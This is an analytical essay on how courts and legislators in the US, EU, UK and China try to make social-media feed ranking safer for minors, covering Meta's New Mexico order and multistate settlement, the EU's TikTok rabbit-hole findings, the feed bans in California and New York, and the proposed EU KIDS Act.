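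Courts can reject even the safer remedies. Biedscheid was willing to restrict like counts and notifications because he thought they had the least to do with content. But in 2025 a federal appeals court blocked, on free-speech grounds, a California rule that hid like counts from minors by default. Meta has also challenged the same law's limits on personalized feeds for minors, arguing in its complaint that people use its services for a wide range of speech that the First Amendment protects (Meta, 2025).

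### Meta's settlement with the states

A company can agree to changes that a court might not be able to impose. In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over alleged harms to children. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia on 26 August, less than ten days after the trial began. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

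Meta guaranteed about $12 billion, which states can spend on programmes such as youth mental health services and after-school activities. The total could rise to $17.1 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. If they do, Meta will also extend its night-time block and tighten its daily limit. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

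The table compares the settlement with the New Mexico order. Some details of the settlement come from a summary by EPIC, a privacy group.

| | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for minors | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day by default; a parent can raise it |
| Night | No push notifications | No access by default |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
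| Autoplay | Unchanged | Teenagers can turn it off |
| Infinite scroll | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Ranking of posts | Unchanged | Unchanged by default; teenagers can switch to a chronological feed |
| Oversight | Reports to the court; no monitor | Independent auditor |

The settlement goes further on ranking, but only for teenagers who choose the chronological feed or whose parents require it. Few people use the controls that platforms offer, so most teenagers will probably keep the engagement ranking. Those most likely to be harmed may also be the least likely to switch, because they find the engagement-ranked feed hard to stop using.

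Several critics focus on this default. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents and doesn't address algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) blames Meta's advertising business, which sells young people's attention. A two-hour limit reduces how much of that attention Meta can sell, but Meta still earns more if teenagers see more advertisements within those two hours.

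The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. The states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

The settlement partly answers one of Biedscheid's objections, that a court can't fairly restrict one company when its rivals do the same thing. The states can't bind TikTok through a contract with Meta, but they gave themselves a reason to pursue TikTok, since a similar deal with it would release another $5 billion. Meta has also published an open letter calling on TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar restrictions, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. Meta would pay more if they did, but it would also have less reason to fear losing teenagers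 to them.

Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side gets everything it wants in a settlement. The states gave up the chance of a stronger order but avoided years of appeals over whether a court could make one. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues that Meta has conceded that the law can regulate platform design. That may be true politically, but Meta's consent doesn't establish in law that a judge could impose the same terms on a company that objects.

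### Does liability make platforms safer?

Supporters of these cases think that companies will build safety in once they have to pay for harm. A company has little reason to remove a feature that earns it money while families and schools bear the costs, and liability shifts some of those costs back to the company. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, summed up the settlement's message as "build child safety in, or courts and legislatures will make you".

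The New Mexico case gives some support to this view. Biedscheid found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the case. Lawsuits elsewhere, new laws and bad publicity also put pressure on Meta to improve them, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement this case produced.

Critics worry that platforms would suppress lawful speech too if they were liable for what they amplify, as the legal scholar Daphne Keller argued in her 2021 essay *Amplification and Its Discontents*. Suppose a platform risks a large penalty whenever its recommendations worsen someone's eating disorder. It could try to separate harmful dieting videos from advice by people who have recovered, but it would sometimes get this wrong. It would be cheaper and safer for the platform to stop recommending anything about eating disorders, and people who needed the recovery advice would then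 lose those recommendations.

How serious this problem is depends on the remedy. A limit on hours or notifications gives Meta no reason to avoid particular subjects, but a large award for "psychological harm" gives it reason to avoid any that a future plaintiff might mention. The New Mexico decision contains both kinds of remedy, although Biedscheid tried to reduce the danger by specifying what Meta has to do. He also recognised that social media helps members of marginalized groups find supportive communities they may lack offline, a benefit that excessive caution could destroy.

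The order's protections for minors also affect adults. If Meta believes a user is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat them as a minor until they verify their age. If its software wrongly classified 2% of a million adults as minors, 20,000 adults would have to prove their age or accept the version for minors. They can appeal, but some people have good reasons not to give Meta an identity document.

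The multistate settlement is also open to a democratic objection, because lawyers negotiated terms that now cover teenagers in most of the country. A legislature would normally hold hearings, where teenagers who rely on Instagram for support could object to a two-hour limit. But voters in most states elect the attorney general, and the coalition was bipartisan. The settlement is easier to defend as a response to slow legislatures than as a replacement for legislation.

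### Delay and proof

Court cases take a long time. Witnesses in New Mexico's case against Meta described an internal report showing that the company knew by 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like". The state sued in 2023 and won its order in 2026. A child who was 13 at the time of the report was about 21 by then, too old for any of the new protections.

Further delay is likely. Meta said it would appeal, and PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) noted that the company had no deadline for introducing the measures, which apply only to children in New Mexico. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during an appeal. Platforms also replace their software faster than courts decide cases. X has rebuilt its ranking system since researchers tested new rankers there in 2024, so an order based on evidence about the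 old system could require changes to parts that no longer exist.

Plaintiffs also have to prove that the company caused the harm. Researchers still disagree about how much social media affects teenagers' mental health, and Meta's experts testified that the studies don't definitively establish a causal link. Biedscheid considered that approach to causation too restrictive. The law required him to find only that Meta had contributed substantially to the harm, even if it wasn't the main cause. He cited a California case in which makers of lead paint were liable even though other companies had sold it too.

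This standard makes it easier to hold a company responsible but gives little guidance on what to change. The main statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert witness who analysed a 2023 survey of the state's students. He estimated that 21% of those with at least one mental health concern wouldn't have had it without social media. Even if he is right, the figure covers all platforms and all ways of using them, so it doesn't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of lost sleep, cruel messages or contact with predators.

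If ranking accounts for a third of the harm in Ward's estimate, a perfect ranking would prevent 7% of the cases and leave the other 14%. If it accounts for a tenth, a perfect ranking would prevent about 2%. A judge can order Meta to pay for treatment without knowing ranking's share of the harm, but would need at least a rough estimate of it to justify ordering a redesign of the feed. Randomized experiments on teenagers' feeds could provide that estimate, and Meta is in the best position to run them.

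### What money changes

A penalty for past conduct doesn't by itself change what is profitable. Once Meta has paid, the ranking that earned the most money last year will probably earn the most next year. The company has a financial reason to change it only if it expects to pay again.

A company that cares only about money will avoid a harmful design if:

chance of having to pay × size of the penalty > profit from the design

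Suppose a design brings a company an extra $1 billion a year for eight years before a court rules on it. If the company expects a one-in-four chance of a $12 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $3 billion, less than the $8 billion the design would bring in. If several other companies then lose similar cases and the company raises its estimate to three in four, the expected penalty rises to $9 billion, more than the design would bring in. A verdict against one company can therefore deter others, even if the verdict comes too late to help the people in the original case.

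Deterrence works best if companies know what they have to do differently. Snapchat or TikTok can learn from the New Mexico order that notifying children at night is risky. They can learn much less about how to rank videos, since Biedscheid blamed engagement ranking but didn't describe an acceptable alternative. A cautious company might add more warnings and parental controls, which are easy to show to a jury, and leave its ranking unchanged.

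The New Mexico fund is meant to pay for treating children who are already ill, which no change to a feed could do. It doesn't pay damages to individual families, who have to bring their own cases. The multistate settlement leaves those cases and school districts' lawsuits open, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

### Disclosure and honest claims

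Lawsuits also uncover information that auditors rarely get. During discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can demand the other's documents, Meta had to give the states its internal research on the risks of its designs, and its witnesses had to answer questions about it under oath. By contrast, outsiders saw Facebook's internal research on the effects of its 2018 ranking change only through a leak.

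The New Mexico order also requires Meta to keep disclosing some information. Meta publishes figures on how often people see content that breaks its rules, but Biedscheid found them hard to reach and insufficient to inform users of the risks, so he required clearer information inside the apps. He also ordered Meta to maintain its data library for researchers and to let university oversight boards, not Meta, decide who qualifies to use it. Researchers could use the library to study harms that the court didn't address, but not to test a different ranking.

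Courts have more freedom to punish misleading statements about a feed than to change the feed, because the First Amendment doesn't protect deceptive claims about a product. In a separate case, New Mexico won a much larger judgment this way after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, and at $5,000 each the penalty would have been about $219 billion. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, growing by 15% a year until Meta pays. *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (PBS News, 2026) describes it as the largest fine the company has faced.

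Judgments like this could help enforce values that a platform has chosen and announced. If a company said that its feed showed teenagers no more than a certain share of dieting videos, and its own data proved otherwise, a state could sue over the false claim without asking a judge to write a ranking formula. But the threat of such suits also gives companies a reason to avoid specific promises, because a company that says only that it cares about well-being is harder to sue than one that publishes a target and misses it, unless a law requires it to publish a target.

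## Can the law require safer ranking before harm occurs?

A law can impose duties on every platform before anyone has sued. Franck and Peitz explain that waiting for abuses works badly with rankings because a ranking is a continuous series of design choices rather than a single act that an authority can spot and punish. Users also often can't tell why an item appears near the top. Franck and Peitz write about competition between businesses, but the same problems apply to a teenager's feed.

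Governments have tried four kinds of duty. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| Duty | Who must comply | What the law asks for | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks (EU) | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess the risks that the design creates, and reduce them | Preliminary findings against TikTok's feed, no final decision |
| Keep harmful material out of children's feeds (UK) | Services that children are likely to use | Filter out the worst material and show less of some other kinds | Early fines for breaches of other duties |
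| Turn off a feature (California, New York) | Social media with personalised feeds | No such feed for minors, in most cases unless a parent agrees | California's laws are in court; New York's rules start in January 2027 |
| Promote values (China) | Providers of recommendation algorithms in mainland China | Uphold "mainstream" values | Registration and inspection campaigns |

### What the EU already requires

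Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why. Under Article 38, the largest services must also offer a version of each recommender that does not profile users, meaning that it does not use personal data to predict things about them. Amazon asked the EU's General Court to free its shop from this obligation (CURIA, 2025), but the court dismissed the case in November 2025.

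A company can offer the unprofiled feed and still steer people away from it. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) tells platforms to present both options equally and to stop collecting data for profiling while the unprofiled feed is on. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve people's choice of feed after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled one.

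Articles 34 and 35 could do more, because they also apply to the default feed. Article 34 requires the largest services to assess the "systemic risks" of their design at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to minors, public health, elections and mental well-being. They also include harm to freedom of expression, so a company can't treat suppressing lawful posts as harmless. Article 35 then requires safeguards that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", in the words of the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings the national regulators together.

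These duties have already led one company to withdraw a feature. In spring 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest services, opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back to the EU. But the scheme was new, easy to identify and separate from the main app, so TikTok lost little by giving it up. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was over paid verification badges, an advertising database and researchers' access to data, so it didn't concern ranking either.

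### The cases against TikTok's feed

The Commission opened its main case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. About 170 million people in the EU use the app, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). The Commission has since issued several sets of preliminary findings in the case, two of which concern the feed.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out preliminary findings from 6 February on infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission said TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It found TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too dependent on parents' time and skill. It wants TikTok to change its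 basic design by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform.

The findings of 6 November concern "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". The case is therefore about harm from repetition, which moderators can't prevent by removing videos.

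The Commission judged TikTok's safeguards against repetition ineffective. It said that the "dispersion" software, which is supposed to vary the feed, did not work well enough, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stopped having an effect after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what people say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch. According to Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, a TikTok representative replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that the company gives users direct control over what they see.

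None of these findings is final. TikTok can examine and contest the evidence, and the Commission could still change its mind. If it confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which could happen next year according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The Commission sensibly keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this means outsiders can't yet judge how well the 20,000 videos support its conclusions. Results from Amnesty International's test accounts are consistent with the Commission's findings, but have the limits of all test-account research.

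### Compliance on paper

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly viewing "concentrated content" may affect well-being even if every video follows the rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines how the report rates this risk. TikTok includes it in a broad category of "online engagement risks", which also covers dangerous challenges and contact between users. The whole category receives one rating, which is medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after them.

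The evidence for that improvement includes the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals isn't evidence of whether it works. The report also doesn't say how many similar videos in a row TikTok allows, and it gives the number of people who adopt the tools TikTok offers users without measuring what those tools change.

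TikTok may have much better evidence than this. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that TikTok had denied a control group of about 10% of its users changes intended to prevent repeated exposure. Chase Nasca, a member of that group, killed himself at 16 in February 2022, after his feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. His death shows why companies shouldn't withhold a safety measure for years. But since the group exists, comparing its feeds with other users' feeds would show how much the changes reduced repetition, and a risk report under Article 34 ought to include that result.

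### The UK's rules for children's feeds

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 specifies what children should not see, whereas the EU's law leaves each company to work out its own risks. Services that children are likely to use must prevent them from encountering pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, applied this duty to recommender systems in its children's codes, which took effect on 25 July 2025. A service with a medium or high risk of carrying such material should keep anything likely to be of that kind out of children's feeds. It should also give less prominence to other harmful material, including bullying, violent content and dangerous stunts. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

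A service may depart from the codes if it can show that it meets the Act's duties in another way, but following the codes counts as compliance, so a cautious company has good reason to follow them exactly. The word "likely" lets software filter on suspicion, without waiting for a moderator. If the software makes an error, a child misses one recommendation and the author's post isn't deleted, although repeated errors could hide a charity's advice on recovering from an eating disorder.

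The codes deal less well with harm from repetition. Ofcom asks services to reduce the prominence of content that promotes hopelessness or shames people's bodies, partly because the harm can build up. But ordinary recipe videos fit none of the categories, no matter how many a girl sees.

The most visible change in products has been age checks, which a service needs before it can treat children's feeds differently. Ofcom's early fines were for missing age checks on pornography sites and for ignoring its requests for information, not for what a feed recommended. Dittmer cites research by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, that found a rise in risks to children on TikTok between 2023 and 2025. That period ended at about the time the codes took effect, so the research provides a baseline for judging the codes but can't show whether they worked.

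### Banning personalised feeds for minors

Legislators in California and New York avoided deciding what is harmful by regulating the method of ranking. In 2024, both states passed laws that forbid "addictive feeds" for under-18s unless a parent consents. An addictive feed is, roughly, one that uses information associated with the user or the user's device to select or order other people's posts. Chronological feeds are still legal.

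New York's law also requires platforms to confirm users' ages and restricts overnight notifications, according to MediaPost's *NY Social Media Restrictions Take Effect In January* (2026). Kalau (2026) reports in *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds* that the state completed its rules in July 2026 and that they apply from 25 January 2027. Their effects are not yet known.

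California's law has been in litigation for most of its existence. In August 2026 Meta asked for an order against it, warning that the company would otherwise "have to fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). In October the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended the law before a federal appeals court, arguing that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive", as MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports. California had meanwhile gone further with a second law, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*. Google, Meta and TikTok have sued over that law too, and Calvert (2026), in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, urges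 the courts to block it. The platforms object mainly on First Amendment grounds.

Meta's warning suggests that the law would have a real effect, whereas no one has shown that Article 27 has one. The law is also easy to audit, because an inspector only has to check whether personal data affect the order of posts, not what the posts are about.

The weakness of a feature ban is that it forbids a technique rather than a result. A platform could show every teenager the posts that drew the most replies across the state. That feed would use nothing about the individual teenager, so it might well be legal, but angry posts would do well in it. Read literally, the definition could also forbid a safeguard that holds back a fifth dieting video in a row, because the software has to track what the viewer has just watched. Regulators or courts would then need to make an exception. The trials of chronological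 feeds don't settle whether this trade-off is worthwhile for teenagers, because they tested adults and found mixed results.

### China's "mainstream values"

China is the clearest example of a government writing values into ranking by law. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", which in official usage means what the Communist Party endorses. Providers must also display such material prominently on home pages, in lists of trending topics and in other highly visible places.

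Western campaigners would welcome much of the rest. The provisions forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They require providers to let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels an algorithm has attached to them, and to give minors extra protection. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

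Large Chinese apps now have the off switch, and the regulator publishes a register with short descriptions of the algorithms. The effect on the feeds themselves is much less clear, because independent researchers can't freely test such a policy in China and publish what they find. In November 2024 the authorities began a campaign against "information cocoons", feeds that narrow what people see, so they apparently didn't think the provisions had solved that problem.

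Fines under the provisions reach only 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, but companies also risk having their apps closed. In 2018, before the provisions existed, regulators permanently closed a popular joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance's founder apologised publicly, promised to build socialist values into the company's technology, and said he would expand its staff of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Even a government that could close a company's app relied on moderators as well as on ranking.

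This is the hardest case for anyone who wants the law to set a feed's values, because the techniques researchers use to reduce hostility can also promote loyalty to a party. Democracies face this risk too, because even if one government uses the law to promote civility, a later one could use it to decide who is being uncivil.

A better reply is that a duty to limit how often children see videos about self-harm, or how long they scroll at night, does not favour one side of a political argument the way a duty to promote approved opinions does. The EU's law is not entirely neutral, since it requires companies to assess risks to "civic discourse", and people disagree about what harms it. However, companies there can challenge the Commission in independent courts and the public can argue about its decisions, and these protections matter as much as the wording of the duty.

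### What the EU has proposed

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would regulate the ranking formula more directly than the Digital Services Act does. It builds on July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the guidelines the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from explicit ones, such as chosen preferences and survey answers.

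The proposed Article 10 would make this distinction binding for minors. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, it would require recommenders to:

- give the most weight to preferences that users have stated
- turn off, by default, recommendations based on implicit signals from a minor's behaviour
- use no personal data from outside the service
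- avoid suggesting content that endangers minors, including through repetition

Companies would also have to evaluate their recommenders on quality, safety and mental health. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that Article 9 would forbid designs that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. These rules would apply to all users unless the service has established that they are over 18, so an adult who refuses an age check would get the minors' feed.

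It's unclear how platforms would rank the feed of a teenager who states no preferences, and few people use the controls they already have. Platforms would probably have to ask more questions, which could finally give survey signals a large role in ranking. A girl with an eating disorder might say she wants dieting videos, but the rule on repetition could still limit how many she gets.

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, takes a weaker approach for consumers in general. It would give them an off switch for addictive features, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, complains that the EU still wants users to do the work, and the evidence on unused settings supports that complaint. Still, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the two proposals are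 the first EU legislative texts to include the term "addictive design" in their operative part. Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on each, and may change them considerably.

### Keeping teenagers off instead

Many governments now prefer the simpler measure of stopping young people from having accounts. Australia's ban for under-16s began in December 2025, and the UK has announced one for the same age group. In *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, LaCasse compares these bans with the European proposal, which would bar children under 13 from holding accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could have only a limited account that a parent sets up, and could use it for at most an hour a day.

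An account ban has one advantage over every duty described above, because nobody has to decide what a safe ranking is. It also answers Haidt's concern about teenagers who quit alone, since their friends would have to leave too. But a ban doesn't change the software. A boy in Sydney who turns 16 gets the same engagement ranking that lawmakers considered unfit for him a day earlier, and vulnerable adults get it all along. Dittmer of Amnesty International, which campaigns for changes to TikTok's design, regards the bans as a quick fix that regulates children instead of companies. The KIDS Act would combine age limits with design rules for those aged 15 to 17, so a government doesn't have to choose between the two.

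### Vague duties and rigid ones

A vague duty can cover designs not yet invented, but it leaves a company unsure what to do and lets it argue for years that it has done enough. Dittmer blames the slow enforcement of the Digital Services Act on this vagueness. Companies write their own risk reports, and regulators must then prove that the safeguards are inadequate without having set a clear standard beforehand. The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach its preliminary findings on rabbit holes.

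Even a large fine deters less when the case takes years. Suppose a compulsive design adds 3% to a company's worldwide revenue each year, and a case lasts three years. The design earns the company 9% of a year's revenue, while the maximum fine is 6%. The comparison is rough, because revenue isn't profit and the Commission can add daily penalties if a company ignores its decision. But a company that expects a long case has little financial reason to change early.

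Precise rules are quicker to enforce but easier to get wrong. Suppose a law capped dieting videos at 10% of those recommended to a minor. A girl who watched 400 videos in a day could legally see 40 about dieting, while a feed that showed another girl 15 out of 50 would break the law. A limit on the number per day would fix this, but it could also restrict recipes for a teenager who cooks. Legislators are unlikely to find the right figure at the first attempt, and amending a law takes years.

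The proposed Digital Fairness Act contains one way around this for manipulative interfaces, though not for ranking. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could add designs to a blacklist without a new law, and warns that people will question how much of such a ban the legislature may delegate. A law on ranking could similarly name an outcome to limit, such as repeated exposure of minors to content about self-harm, require each company to measure and publish it, and let a regulator revise the limit as evidence came in. Companies could still choose how to meet the limit, whether with dispersion, surveys, a chronological feed or something new.

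The KIDS Act would make such a scheme easier to enforce by reversing the burden of proof. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, says in Rijo's report that "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design". TikTok could then no longer cite removal figures to support a claim about repetition. It would have to publish how many similar videos its users see in a row, and a regulator with access to its data could check the number.
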